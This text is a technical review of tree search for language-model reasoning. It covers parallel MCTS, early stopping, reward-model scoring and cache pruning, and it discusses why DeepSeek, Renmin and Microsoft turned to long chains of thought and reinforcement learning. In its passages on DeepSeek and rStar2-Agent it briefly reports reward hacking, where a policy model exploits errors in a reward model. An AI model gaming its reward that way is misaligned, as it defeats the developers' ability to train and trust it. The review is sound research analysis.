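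The full system's accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary beam search. With the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, it ranged from 0.6 percentage points lower to 1.4 points higher across three test sets and two beam sizes.

### Running MCTS rounds in parallel

If a server started eight rounds of MCTS at once with the ordinary selection rule, all eight would choose the same path, because values and visit counts don't change until a rollout finishes.

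Kim and colleagues avoid this by counting unfinished rollouts as visits. They adapted the idea from WU-UCT, an older method for parallel MCTS, to the PUCT rule, and call the result WU-PUCT. If O is the number of rollouts that have started at a node but not finished, a child's total is

V(child) + c · P(child) · √( N(parent) + O(parent) ) / ( 1 + N(child) + O(child) )

In WU-PUCT, each unfinished rollout lowers the bonus of the child it passes through and slightly raises the bonuses of the others. In the earlier PUCT example, A, B and C had values of 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, visit counts of 6, 2 and 2, and probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, with c = 0.5. Ordinary PUCT would send every parallel rollout through A. WU-PUCT sends the first six through A and the seventh through B, because by then A's total has fallen from 0.84 to 0.79 and B's has risen from 0.76 to 0.80. The rule also spreads the six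 rollouts over the branches below A.

The values remain out of date until the rollouts finish, so a parallel search chooses with less information than a serial one. To measure the effect, Kim and colleagues took the 100 MATH-500 problems on which serial MCTS had generated the most text and ran one search at a time. More parallel rollouts reduced latency, but less than proportionally, because early in a search the tree has few places to start them. Accuracy varied slightly.

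SPEX predicts which nodes the main search will select, without changing the order of that search. It simulates the next k selections, raising the visit counts after each one, and has the policy model work on those nodes in advance. The predictions are often good because a node's value is an average over many rollouts and changes slowly. Work on a wrongly predicted node may still be useful, since the search may select that node in a later round.

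Zhong and colleagues report that SPEX made two versions of MCTS 1.8 to 3 times as fast. Serial search leaves more of the GPU idle than beam search does, so SPEX can speed it up more. These speedups also include the effect of a rule for stopping early. Accuracy, averaged over the four search algorithms, was 0.3 to 4.1 points higher with SPEX for every combination of model and test set. The largest differences were on competitions with few problems, so the safest conclusion is that SPEX did not reduce accuracy.

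### Stopping early

Parallel rounds shorten a search without reducing its total work. Stopping early does both, if the system can tell when further search is pointless.

The simplest rule, positive early exit, ends the search once a solution scores above a set threshold. It saves more text in MCTS than in beam search. MCTS may find a good solution in its first few rounds, but by the time beam search completes its first solution, it has already written most of the others.

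Positive early exit doesn't shorten the search when every solution scores badly. For these problems, Kim and colleagues propose negative early exit, which stops the search once no leaf in the tree can lead to a score that reaches the threshold. They score a path by multiplying its step scores, none of which can exceed 1, so the score can't rise as the path grows. For example, a path with step scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 has a score of 0.24, and no continuation can bring it up to a threshold of 0.3.

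This strict rule applied to only about 5 percent of MATH-500 problems, because a single leaf above the threshold keeps the search going. The researchers therefore relax the rule by ignoring branches whose first step scored low. Such branches rarely reach the threshold later, but the relaxed rule no longer guarantees that further search would fail. Even the strict rule's guarantee covers only scores, so if the reward model underrates a correct line of reasoning, the search may stop before solving a problem it could have solved.

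The system uses the freed capacity to run more parallel rollouts for other searches, a step the paper calls boosting. It favours long-running searches and those whose best score is within 10 percent of the threshold.

Kim and colleagues tested these methods on four H100 GPUs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, varying the rate at which requests arrived. Compared with serial MCTS, positive exit reduced p99 latency by a factor of 1.38 on average, and adding negative exit raised this to 1.49. Boosting contributed a further factor of 1.07, for a total of about 1.6. The full system's best result was a factor of 2.83. But boosting reduced throughput by 20 percent with the Qwen model on AMC problems, where most searches needed only a few rollouts.

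The full system was slightly less accurate than serial MCTS in all four comparisons:

| Method | MATH-500, Llama | MATH-500, Qwen | AMC, Llama | AMC, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial MCTS | 75.3% | 88.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Full system | 74.8% | 87.6% | 55.0% | 65.0% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the changes mainly to rounding differences in parallel arithmetic. The AMC set has only 40 problems, so the largest drop is three problems. Still, a small loss would be unsurprising in a system that stops at the first good score and abandons hard problems.

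SPEX instead stops by a vote in which it adds up the rewards for each answer. The search ends when it has a minimum number of answers and the leading answer's total exceeds the runner-up's by more than half the average reward of the runner-up's solutions. Suppose the leader has a total of 2.4 and the runner-up has two solutions with rewards of 0.6 and 0.8. The lead is 1.0 and the required margin is 0.35, so the search can stop. The required margin is small, since a lead of one typical solution is enough. In deep, lopsided trees, however, Zhong and colleagues found that most answers came from the shallower branches and that those answers were more often correct. The stopping rule alone made the search about 1.2 times as fast.

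### Parallel search with fewer detours

Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Parallel Tree Search for Efficient LLM Reasoning*, combine parallel expansion with rules for dropping weak paths. Their method, DPTS, repeats these steps:

1. It estimates from the free GPU memory how many nodes it can extend together.
2. It gives some of these places to the paths it is already pursuing and the rest to the most promising other nodes, using the policy model's confidence as its guide.
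3. The policy model extends all of them in parallel, even if they are at different depths.
4. If the best continuation of a pursued path falls below a confidence threshold, DPTS stops pursuing it. If one of the other nodes is above a second threshold, DPTS starts pursuing it.

At first, each threshold is a fixed fraction of the average confidence so far. After five paths have finished, the stopping threshold rises to the highest confidence seen, so only a few paths continue and the search soon ends.

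These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B, with a process reward model scoring the solutions:

| Method | MATH-500 accuracy | Time per problem | GSM8K accuracy | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTS | 75.2% | 121.5 s | 89.6% | 79.7 s |
| Beam search | 72.4% | 106.9 s | 86.7% | 36.5 s |
| Best-of-N | 71.6% | 91.3 s | 88.2% | 34.9 s |
| DPTS | 76.2% | 53.5 s | 89.4% | 20.0 s |

DPTS was 2.3 times as fast as MCTS on MATH-500 and 4 times as fast on GSM8K, at about the same accuracy. It was also faster and more accurate than best-of-N, which most papers on faster search don't compare against. But with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on GSM8K, both methods took about 27 seconds, though DPTS was much more accurate.

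Most of the time saved comes from searching less. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, parallel expansion alone reduced the time from 117 to 108 seconds and raised accuracy from 56.6 to 58.8 percent. Both changes make sense if the search uses the extra speed to build a larger tree before stopping at the same limit. Dividing the places between pursued paths and other nodes reduced the time to 77 seconds, and the rules for switching between them reduced it to 45 seconds, with an accuracy of 59.2 percent.

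The size of the speed-up depends on how long the baseline is allowed to run. Ding and colleagues note that standard MCTS had no rule for stopping early, so it often ran until it reached a time or memory limit. With a 72-billion-parameter model and a limit of 250 seconds, MCTS took 248 seconds on average and reached 67.0 percent, while DPTS reached 74.7 percent in 201 seconds. A version of MCTS with positive early exit would have been a harder baseline to beat.

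### Scoring less often

Beam search usually scores every step, although the scores often barely change from one step to the next. Chen, Lu and colleagues therefore made the interval between scores adjustable. Their method, VG-Search, scores once every g steps:

1. The policy model writes B₁ × B₂ first steps.
2. The reward model scores them, and the search keeps the best B₁.
3. The policy model extends each survivor by g − 1 steps, without scoring or branching.
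4. It then writes B₂ alternative next steps for each survivor.
5. The search returns to step 2 until the solutions are complete.

With g = 1, this is ordinary beam search. Suppose solutions have 12 steps and the search keeps 16 partial solutions with four continuations each. At g = 1, the policy model writes 12 × 64 = 768 steps, and the reward model scores all of them. At g = 3, there are four rounds, each with 16 × 2 = 32 extension steps and 64 branching steps, so the policy model writes 384 steps and the reward model scores 256. The number of scores falls by two-thirds, but halving the writing usually saves more computation, because each step takes many tokens to write and only one call to score.

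The best interval depends on the model and the problem. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was most accurate at g = 3, using about a quarter of the computation that g = 1 needed to reach a slightly lower accuracy. Llama-3.2-3B, a weaker model with no special training in mathematics, did best when the reward model scored every step. Harder problems generally needed more frequent scoring.

The researchers chose g for each difficulty level on 250 separate problems and then tested VG-Search on MATH-500. Computation is in the paper's relative units:

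| Candidates | VG-Search | Beam search | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 90.1% (6,145) | 87.0% (12,010) | 87.6% (11,952) |
| 128 | 90.1% (12,290) | 89.3% (24,021) | 87.4% (23,904) |
| 256 | 90.4% (28,189) | 88.8% (48,042) | 87.2% (47,808) |

VG-Search was more accurate than both with 41 to 49 percent less computation. DVTS, which searches separate subtrees, came closer, with 89.2 to 89.7 percent accuracy for the same computation as beam search. MATH-500 comes with difficulty labels, but a system answering new questions would have to estimate difficulty first. The computation figures also count only arithmetic. The researchers' timing tests show that larger intervals reduce latency too, but they don't show by how much at equal accuracy.

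Scoring fewer steps helps most when the reward model writes out its checks, which can take longer than writing the solutions. *GICA* (Amiri, V and colleagues) treats the choice of which steps to check as a bandit problem, a standard model of deciding which option to test next when every test uses resources. For example, if a solution already has two clearly bad steps, checking the rest is unlikely to put it among the best. GICA also uses the result of checking one step to judge related steps in other solutions, and it stops once it has identified the K best solutions with enough confidence.

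On three sets of mathematics problems, GICA matched the accuracy of checking every step. It needed 4.6 times fewer calls to the reward model than competing bandit methods and ran 4.5 times faster. Those methods already skip some checks, so the saving over checking every step could be larger.

In *Guided by Gut*, Ghasemabadi, Mills and colleagues replace the reward model with the policy model's own confidence at each step, which they make more reliable through reinforcement learning. This removes the scoring time and the memory needed for a second model. But a model can be confident in its own mistakes, and an independent reward model is more likely to catch them. HSRM's small network, which takes the policy model's hidden states as input, would be a compromise between the two if it can learn to score unfinished solutions.

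### Keeping the cache small

Serving software such as SGLang stores the shared KV cache as a tree. The memory saved by sharing depends on which partial solutions the search keeps.

The algorithm in *ETS* accounts for shared steps when it prunes. If partial solutions A, B and C have ten steps each, and A and B share nine while C shares none with either, then keeping A and B requires 11 steps in the cache, but keeping A and C requires 20. Because the cache space a partial solution adds depends on which others are kept, the algorithm chooses the whole set at once by integer linear programming, a standard method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices. It rewards high scores, with the same weights as REBASE, and penalises each step that must stay in the cache.

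With only these two terms, the search would tend to keep A and B and drop C, even if C were the only one with a different idea. The algorithm therefore also rewards sets that cover different meanings, so it can drop B and keep C if B only rewords A.

Compared with REBASE, the average cache was 1.8 times smaller and throughput was 1.4 times higher, with little loss of accuracy. This probably helps wide searches most, because they need the largest caches.

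FastTTS changes the order in which the GPU processes candidates, without changing which candidates are chosen. If only some of them fit in memory, it processes continuations of the same partial solution one after another, so their shared text stays in the cache. It also gives the reward model less memory than the policy model, because the reward model works well with a small cache. To set the division, it considers every feasible batch size for the reward model, assigns the remaining memory to the policy model, and picks the option with the shortest predicted time. This calculation takes less than a millisecond. If GPU memory is very short, FastTTS can move the idle model's cache to the computer's main memory.

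With 1.5 GB of memory for the cache, processing related candidates together raised goodput by 58 percent, and adding the unequal division brought the gain to 145 percent. With 14 GB, Chen, Liang and colleagues found much smaller benefits.

### Compared with what?

Multiplying the speed-ups of different methods overstates the combined gain, because several of them use the same idle capacity. Zhong and colleagues combined SPEX with multi-token prediction, in which a small extra module guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them together. For one version of MCTS, running one problem at a time, SPEX alone made the search about 3.1 times as fast and multi-token prediction alone about 2.0 times. Together they made it 4.1 times as fast, rather than the 6.2 times expected if the gains were independent.

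Most of the baselines are also slower versions of the same search. SpecScale's gain over beam search, for example, doesn't show whether a user would get an equally good answer sooner from a model that reasons in one long pass.

The FastTTS paper comes closest to such a comparison. Chen, Liang and colleagues report that a small model with FastTTS can match the accuracy and latency of large cloud models. However, the accuracy target comes from o1-preview and the latency target from two later and stronger OpenAI models, o3-pro and GPT-5, so no single cloud model had both that accuracy and that latency. The cloud models also ran on different hardware, so the result is weak evidence of which way of reasoning is faster.

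Zhong and colleagues came close to a more direct test, because two of their policy models, DeepSeek-R1-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, can write a long chain of thought on their own. SPEX sped up tree search with both, but the researchers compared accuracy only between searches with and without SPEX. They didn't report the accuracy of the same models answering in a single pass.

The earlier worked estimate suggests what such a test might find. In that estimate, serial MCTS took 387 seconds and a long chain of thought took 160. If the search were three times as fast, it would take 129 seconds and beat the long chain. But multi-token prediction works on a single chain too, and if it also doubled the long chain's speed, the chain would take 80 seconds, again less than the search.

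## Why some teams gave up tree search

In December 2024, a month after reporting STILL-1, the Renmin University group reported a successor, STILL-2, which has no reward model or search algorithm and writes its reasoning and answer in one long pass. The two reports have the same three lead authors. In *Imitate, Explore, and Self-Improve*, Min, Chen and colleagues (2024) explain that they wanted to build a system like OpenAI's o1 and had come to doubt that tree search would produce one.

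### The case against STILL-1

Jiang and colleagues' reward model did not work well outside mathematics. They had trained it on solutions to mathematics problems and tested the whole system only on mathematics. To use the same search for chemistry or programming, a developer would need to collect many problems with known answers in that subject, sample solutions to them and retrain the reward model.

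Min and colleagues also considered search too slow for practical use. They give no timings, so this reason is based on their experience with the system. It is easy to believe, since the earlier estimate for a search with STILL-1's settings was about two minutes for only seven rounds.

The group also could not keep improving the model through more training. STILL-1's design allows the policy model and the reward model to improve each other. A better reward model picks more useful pairs of solutions for training the policy model, and the policy model's new solutions then train the next reward model. But the second round of preference training lowered the policy model's accuracy on GSM-Hard. Search still raised accuracy, though the system had to run it again for every question.

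Teams also had a new alternative to tree search. In November 2024, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team released models that reason at length like o1. Outsiders could read these models' full chains of thought, whereas OpenAI shows only a summary of o1's. Several groups had found that fine-tuning on a small number of long chains of thought greatly improved a model's results on hard problems. Min and colleagues therefore guessed that o1 writes its thoughts and its solution in a single pass, with no explicit tree, though the new method could work even if this guess was wrong.

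### Training on successful attempts

STILL-2's training has three phases:

1. Imitate: DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview and QwQ-32B-Preview write long solutions to hard problems in mathematics, programming, science and puzzles. The group removes solutions that are short, repetitive or garbled, and fine-tunes Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the rest.
2. Explore: the fine-tuned model attempts hard problems with known answers, up to 20 times each, until it gets one right.
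3. Self-improve: the group adds the successful attempts to the training data and trains again, starting from the original Qwen model each time. It then returns to the second phase.

Here, an answer key replaces the reward model during training. Checking against the key takes little compute, works in any subject with checkable answers, and can't give a wrong answer a high score, though it does reward correct answers that the model reached by faulty reasoning. Users' questions come without an answer key, so the finished model has to detect its own mistakes as it writes.

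Plain sampling has limits too. A model that solves a problem in 5 percent of attempts has a 64 percent chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, but at a success rate of 1 percent the chance is only 18 percent. The model therefore most often fails to add the hardest problems to its data, although Min and colleagues found those problems the most useful for training.

Min and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization on pairs of correct and incorrect attempts. Training on the thought alone gave an average of 61.0 percent over three test sets, compared with 57.4 percent when the pairs included the written-out solution. The group suggests that the solution follows almost automatically once the thought is right, but warns that these results varied between runs.

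### What STILL-2 achieved

The main results, with two of the models that the group wanted to match, are:

| Model | Borrowed examples | Own examples | MATH-OAI | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before training | 0 | 0 | 80.0% | 13.3% | 43.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 1,100 | 0 | 86.0% | 33.3% | 48.0% |
| Fine-tuned | 1,100 | 1,800 | 89.8% | 40.0% | 56.1% |
| Fine-tuned | 3,900 | 0 | 90.2% | 46.7% | 55.1% |
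| QwQ-32B-Preview | – | – | 90.6% | 50.0% | 65.2% |
| o1-preview | – | – | 85.5% | 44.6% | 72.3% |

The AIME set has only 30 problems, so the improvement from 13.3 to 46.7 percent means going from four solved problems to 14. GPQA has 198 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

When the group trained the model only on mathematics, its GPQA score still rose from 43.4 to 53.0 percent, a gain of about 19 questions. Adding examples from other subjects brought the score to 56.1 percent. Reasoning at length evidently carries over to subjects in which the model had no such training, but the group says its reward model did not carry over to new subjects.

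STILL-2 was less successful at continued improvement through training. Learning from the model's own successful solutions helped mostly in the early rounds, after which the group ran short of hard problems that the model could solve within 20 attempts. The experiment also doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of self-improvement, because the 1,800 examples came from a pool collected from several versions of the model.

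STILL-2 scored far higher than STILL-1, but the comparison is weak evidence against tree search because the two started from different models. STILL-2's Qwen model is four times the size of STILL-1's Llama and scored 80.0 percent on MATH-OAI before any further training, compared with the 70.8 percent that STILL-1 reached with search. A fair test would have added tree search to the same Qwen model.

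STILL-2 may not have been much faster either. Its training examples averaged about 3,200 tokens, if the reported lengths are in tokens. Generating that many would take about 140 seconds at 22.7 tokens per second, the speed Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured for a single chain from another 32-billion-parameter model. STILL-2's tests allowed up to 32,000 tokens per answer, which would take more than 23 minutes at the same speed. However, STILL-2 is much simpler to run, because it is a single model that an ordinary server can handle.

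### DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company trained the model and reports two approaches that failed, process reward models and Monte Carlo tree search.

The method that worked was reinforcement learning with a very simple reward. In the first version, R1-Zero, the model writes 16 answers to each question. A program gives each answer a reward for being correct, and a smaller set of rules rewards the right format. Training then compares the answers with one another. If answer i has reward rᵢ, its advantage is

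Aᵢ = ( rᵢ − mean of the rewards ) / ( standard deviation of the rewards )

If four of 16 answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the text of the correct answers more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. No model has to estimate the value of a partial solution. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training, and its answers grew much longer.

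DeepSeek's first objection to process reward models is that, in general reasoning, it is hard to say where one step ends and the next begins. Researchers had the same difficulty when they split long chains of thought at blank lines. It is also hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct, because automatic labels may be unreliable and human labels are too expensive to collect at scale.

The company's other objection is reward hacking, in which the policy model learns to exploit errors in the reward model. This is more dangerous in training than in search. If a search finds a solution that the reward model overrates, it returns one bad answer, but training on that solution makes similar ones more common in the model's later answers. R1-Zero's training run sampled about 5.3 million answers, which would have given the model many chances to find such errors. DeepSeek did use reward models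 to train R1 for helpfulness and harmlessness on general questions, but it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

DeepSeek based its tree search experiment closely on AlphaGo and AlphaZero. It prompted the language model to mark its reasoning steps with tags, and used MCTS with a pre-trained value model to find answers to the training questions. It then trained both models on the results and repeated the process. In Go, this kind of loop keeps improving the player, because better players produce games that lead to better value estimates.

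DeepSeek's loop of tree search and training did not work well enough for language. A chess position has a few dozen legal moves, while a language model chooses among roughly 100,000 tokens at every position, so the tree grows far faster. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each node, but this could leave the model stuck with a solution that was only better than similar ones. DeepSeek also found it hard to train a sufficiently fine-grained value model, which guides every step of the search. Without a value model that kept improving, the policy model stopped improving too.

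DeepSeek's negative result is about using tree search to improve the model itself over repeated rounds. DeepSeek grants that MCTS can still improve answers at inference, when the model is answering users, if a pre-trained value model guides the search. It also accepts that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers and can help guide a search.

DeepSeek's main reasons do not include latency. The only overhead it stresses is the extra computation that process reward models required during reinforcement learning, which affects training compute, not how long users wait.

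Not every team could use DeepSeek's own method equally well, either. In DeepSeek's early experiments, reinforcement learning brought no meaningful gains on AIME for models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, which tended to produce repetitive text as their answers got longer. Reinforcement learning later worked on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, which scored 22.3 percent on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9 percent for the standard trained version.

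A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0 percent on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, almost the same as STILL-2 scored with 3,900 examples taken from stronger models. Fine-tuning a model of that size on 800,000 examples from R1 produced a score of 72.6 percent. Copying a stronger model's reasoning was therefore more practical for a university group with limited computing power.

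### Kimi k1.5 and Microsoft's second rStar

Moonshot AI published a reasoning model in the same month as R1. Kimi Team's *Kimi k1.5* (2025) reports strong results from reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, without MCTS, value functions or process reward models. The team presents this as a simpler way to train a model. That is a weaker claim than DeepSeek's, because the results don't show that tree search would have failed.

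Microsoft's case is closer to Renmin's, because a group with a successful search system changed its approach. Seven of the eight researchers who wrote *rStar-Math*, which relied on MCTS and a process reward model, also worked on its successor, *rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The newer paper describes a 14-billion-parameter model that reasons in text, writes Python code when needed, reads the output and continues. Reinforcement learning rewards it only for the final answer.

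After 510 steps of reinforcement learning, which took a week on 64 GPUs, the model's score rose from 3.3 to 80.6 percent on AIME 2024 and from 0 to 69.8 percent on AIME 2025. Nearly all of its skill at these problems therefore came from that training. Microsoft AI (2026) has since reported 97.0 percent on AIME 2025 for MAI-Thinking-1, a far larger model also trained with reinforcement learning.

rStar2-Agent still uses Python code, which the first rStar used to check steps, but the model now decides when to run code and what to do with the result. A code call takes 0.3 seconds on average, even with 45,000 calls in one training step.

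If a model is rewarded only for its final answer, training also reinforces any coding errors it made on the way to a correct one. Process reward models were meant to fix this. With ordinary training, 10 to 15 percent of the code calls in correct solutions still contained errors. Shang and colleagues considered rewarding each step or penalising failed code calls, but decided against both because they add complexity and invite reward hacking.

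The team keeps the reward simple and teaches the model to work more cleanly through the choice of training examples. It samples 32 solutions per problem and trains on 16, drawing the wrong ones at random to keep a variety of mistakes and favouring correct ones with few coding or formatting errors.

Shang and colleagues don't defend long chains of thought as the better alternative to search, because they argue that thinking longer is not enough on hard problems. Models often fail to notice their own mistakes or to abandon a bad approach. Running code gives the model evidence from outside its own text, as a reward model does in tree search, but the results of running code are harder to game.

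### Searching inside one text

Some researchers argue that these models still search, but do so in the chain of thought. In the earlier Game of 24 example, a model might try 4 + 9, note that the remaining numbers can't make 24, and start again with 13 − 9. That text is a small depth-first search, with a dead end, a return to the start and a second branch. The model acts as policy model, reward model and search algorithm at once.

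Xiang and colleagues explain why a model doesn't learn to write this way from ordinary solutions. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, about a line that keeps turning around one point until it meets another. The proof takes only a few sentences, but only a handful of more than 600 contestants found it. It begins with a line that divides the points roughly in half, which makes sense only to someone who already knows how the proof ends. Contestants who succeeded had experimented with many drawings first, but the published solution leaves out those experiments.

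They write the full process as

q → z₁ → … → z_K → (s₁, …, sₙ, a)

where q is the question, z₁ to z_K are exploratory thoughts, s₁ to sₙ are the steps of the published solution and a is the answer. Textbooks contain the question, the steps and the answer. A model trained on them learns to jump from q to s₁, which on a hard problem requires it to have found the whole solution before writing a word. If it learns to write the exploratory thoughts as well, it can find the solution on the way. Xiang and colleagues suggest using MCTS and other search algorithms to produce training texts of this kind.

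When a model searches within one text, each new attempt can draw on the failed ones still in the context, whereas the branches of an external tree are normally written without access to each other. The drawbacks are that the model must write the attempts one after another and that dead ends stay in the KV cache. Comparing the two methods, Kimi Team observes that a longer context has the effect of more search steps.

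Several observations fit this account. In DeepSeek's tests on 2024 mathematics competition problems, R1 used fewer than 7,000 thinking tokens on the easy ones and more than 18,000 on the hardest. DeepSeek says the model checks its steps, backtracks and tries other approaches, and calls this ability "in-context search". Xiang and colleagues point to results on HARP, another set of competition problems, where o1's advantage over most ordinary models grew as the problems got harder.

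R1 also did much better than independent samples from an ordinary model. On the 2024 competition problems, it solved 61.8 percent with an average of 8,793 thinking tokens. GPT-4o solved 24.7 percent with 711 tokens, and taking a majority vote over 16 of its answers used about 11,400 tokens but barely improved its score. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that independent samples can't build on one another. That is probably part of the reason, but R1 had also been trained extensively on such problems, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of training from the effect of searching.

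Chains of thought often search badly, which is evidence against the account. In experiments where Liao and colleagues planted errors, models often failed to recover from a bad start. An external search can return to an earlier node and continue from text without the error, but a chain of thought still contains the error and has to overcome it. A model can also write "wait" and appear to reconsider without changing its approach, so the wording alone doesn't prove that it is searching.

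DeepSeek reports that R1's reasoning is sometimes incomplete or stuck on a wrong path. R1 solved 79.8 percent of AIME 2024 problems in an average attempt, but it solved 90.0 percent at least once in 64 attempts. Fresh attempts can therefore solve some problems that a single long chain misses. The company concludes that majority voting or MCTS can complement long reasoning.

A better selector also had little left to gain on this test. A majority vote over R1's samples reached 86.7 percent against a ceiling of 90.0 percent, so a reward model choosing among the same 64 attempts could have solved at most one more problem. A tree search could in principle find solutions that none of those attempts contained.

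This behaviour seems to be search in a loose sense, since the model tries alternatives and discards them. But it lacks the guarantees of an algorithm such as MCTS, whose selection rule eventually returns to neglected branches. In a chain of thought, the model considers an alternative only if it happens to write about it.

### Moving the search into training

A developer can also run a tree search while training a model and then release a model that answers in one pass. The search makes training slower, but users don't have to wait for it.

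Tree search addresses a weakness of training methods that compare a model's answers to the same question. If all 16 answers are wrong, they get the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. Tree search can concentrate sampling on promising partial answers, which makes a first correct answer more likely.

The branches can also be used to identify which steps mattered, because the share of a step's continuations that reach the correct answer works like a soft label for that step. Training can then favour better steps instead of treating every step in a correct solution as equally good. The labels come from checking final answers against the answer key, so no reward model is needed.

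*TreeRL* (2025) is an example of this approach. Its tree search is on-policy, meaning the current version of the model being trained generates the tree. The model therefore learns from the kinds of steps it would take now, rather than from those of an older version or another model.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSearch*, added MCTS to the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been through 3,000 steps of reinforcement learning. They use it only on problems that the model solves in fewer than a quarter of its attempts:

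1. The model writes several candidate next steps and continues until it reaches final answers or the maximum depth.
2. A program checks the answers. If any is correct, the search uses that solution. If none is, it uses the wrong solution about which the model was most confident.
3. The search passes the result, +1 or −1, back along the path. Later steps get more of it than earlier ones. In a path of 20 steps, for example, the fifth step gets a quarter of the full amount.
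4. The search compares all unfinished leaves of the tree, favouring those whose parent has a high value and, slightly, those that are deeper. It extends the best one and returns to step 2.

Comparing all leaves directly is similar to what STILL-1's MCTSG does. Training on confident mistakes is meant instead to correct errors that the model would otherwise repeat. It gave an average accuracy of 62.95 percent, compared with 62.09 percent when the wrong solutions were chosen at random.

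These are the results averaged over six sets of mathematics problems:

| Additional training | Steps | GPU hours | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 61.70% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 325 | 326 | 61.78% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 785 | 789 | 62.08% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1,875 | 1,883 | 62.02% |
| DeepSearch | 50 | 330 | 62.95% |

With about the same computation, DeepSearch was 1.2 points more accurate than ordinary training. The paper's headline figure of 5.7 times fewer GPU hours comes from comparing DeepSearch with the longest ordinary run, which had stopped improving long before it ended. Compared with the 789-hour ordinary run, which was slightly more accurate than the longest one, DeepSearch used 2.4 times fewer GPU hours.

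The gain is real progress for a model whose training had stalled, but it depends on many details of the search. The plain version of DeepSearch lowered accuracy from 61.70 to 60.27 percent, and the method helped only after Wu, Xuan and colleagues made several changes to how it assigns credit and selects nodes. They measured each change on the same six test sets, so part of the final lead may come from picking the version that happened to do best on them.

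The search was also slow. On very hard problems, it took about 190 rounds of 5.7 seconds each, or about 18 minutes per tree, which is too long to wait for an answer to an ordinary question. Training can build many trees at once, but each model update still has to wait for them to finish. Based on the reported totals, a DeepSearch training step took about 25 minutes on average, compared with less than four for an ordinary one. The extra time was worthwhile because the model learned more from each step.

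Researchers were still developing this idea in September 2026, when *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* appeared. RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which R1-Zero and DeepSearch use.

### How much latency explains

The Renmin group gave up tree search for three reasons: it was slow, it needed a reward model for every subject, and the policy model did not improve with more training. Later papers describe faster search methods, but these would have addressed only the first problem.

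Speed also doesn't seem to explain the switch to long chains of thought. In the earlier worked estimate, a long chain of thought took 160 seconds and a parallel beam search took 41. A team that cared mainly about waiting time could have chosen a small beam search or best-of-N. Long chains of thought offered better accuracy from a single model, with nothing else to build or maintain.

Problems with the reward model come up more often than latency. The Renmin group's reward model did not transfer to other subjects, DeepSeek could not train a good enough value model, and both DeepSeek and Microsoft wanted to avoid reward hacking. The survey *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that limited parallelism makes some tree searches slow, and that a larger search can make the answers worse when the reward model is imperfect.

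The teams gave all of these explanations themselves, after they had changed course. Outsiders can check the order of events against code and publication dates, but they can't check the stated reasons in the same way. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026), which uses the R1 report as a case study, notes that papers usually leave out failed attempts. Other teams may have dropped tree search because it was too slow and never written about it.

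Some teams also stopped using tree search in training, where no user is waiting, which is the clearest evidence that latency was not the main cause. If latency had been the only problem, DeepSeek could have kept using MCTS to produce training data, as Microsoft's group had already done successfully in *rStar-Math*. Both groups switched to sampling solutions independently and checking the final answer.

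## Where tree search is still used

DeepSeek and the Renmin group both gave up tree search partly because they could not build a good enough reward model. The method is more promising where a program can check the work, as with formal proofs and code. It can also work with a learned reward model if the tree is very small, as in a video recommendation system that searches only three steps deep.

### Proofs that a program can check

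In Lean, a proof consists of tactics, short commands that each change the proof state (the facts established so far and the goals still to prove). Each tactic is one reasoning step, so the boundaries between steps in the search are clear. Lean runs each candidate tactic and rejects the invalid ones.

This check shows only whether a step is valid. A valid tactic can still lead to a dead end, just as 4 + 9 does in the Game of 24, so a prover also needs an estimate of value. Errors in that estimate waste time, but they can't make the search accept a wrong proof, because Lean also checks the finished proof. The remaining risk is that the formal statement doesn't express the intended problem.

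AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, uses a network of 3 billion parameters both to propose tactics and to estimate value. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, define the reward as −1 for each tactic, so the value of a goal is minus the number of tactics still needed to prove it. Some tactics split a goal into several subgoals that all need a proof, such as the base case and inductive step of a proof by induction. AlphaProof gives the resulting state the value of its hardest subgoal. If the base case needs two more tactics and the inductive step five, the value is −5 rather than −7.

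The search converts the value V into a score,

Q = γ^(−V − 1)

where γ is a constant below 1. With γ = 0.9, a goal that is one tactic away from a proof scores 1, and a goal six tactics away scores 0.59. AlphaProof adds a PUCT exploration bonus to this score and selects the tactic with the highest total. When it has to choose among subgoals, it uses 1 − Q instead, which favours the hardest one. This makes sense because the easier proofs are worthless if the hardest subgoal turns out to be impossible.

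AlphaProof also merges tactics that lead to the same proof state, even when they are worded differently. Searches over ordinary text can only approximate this by comparing words or meanings.

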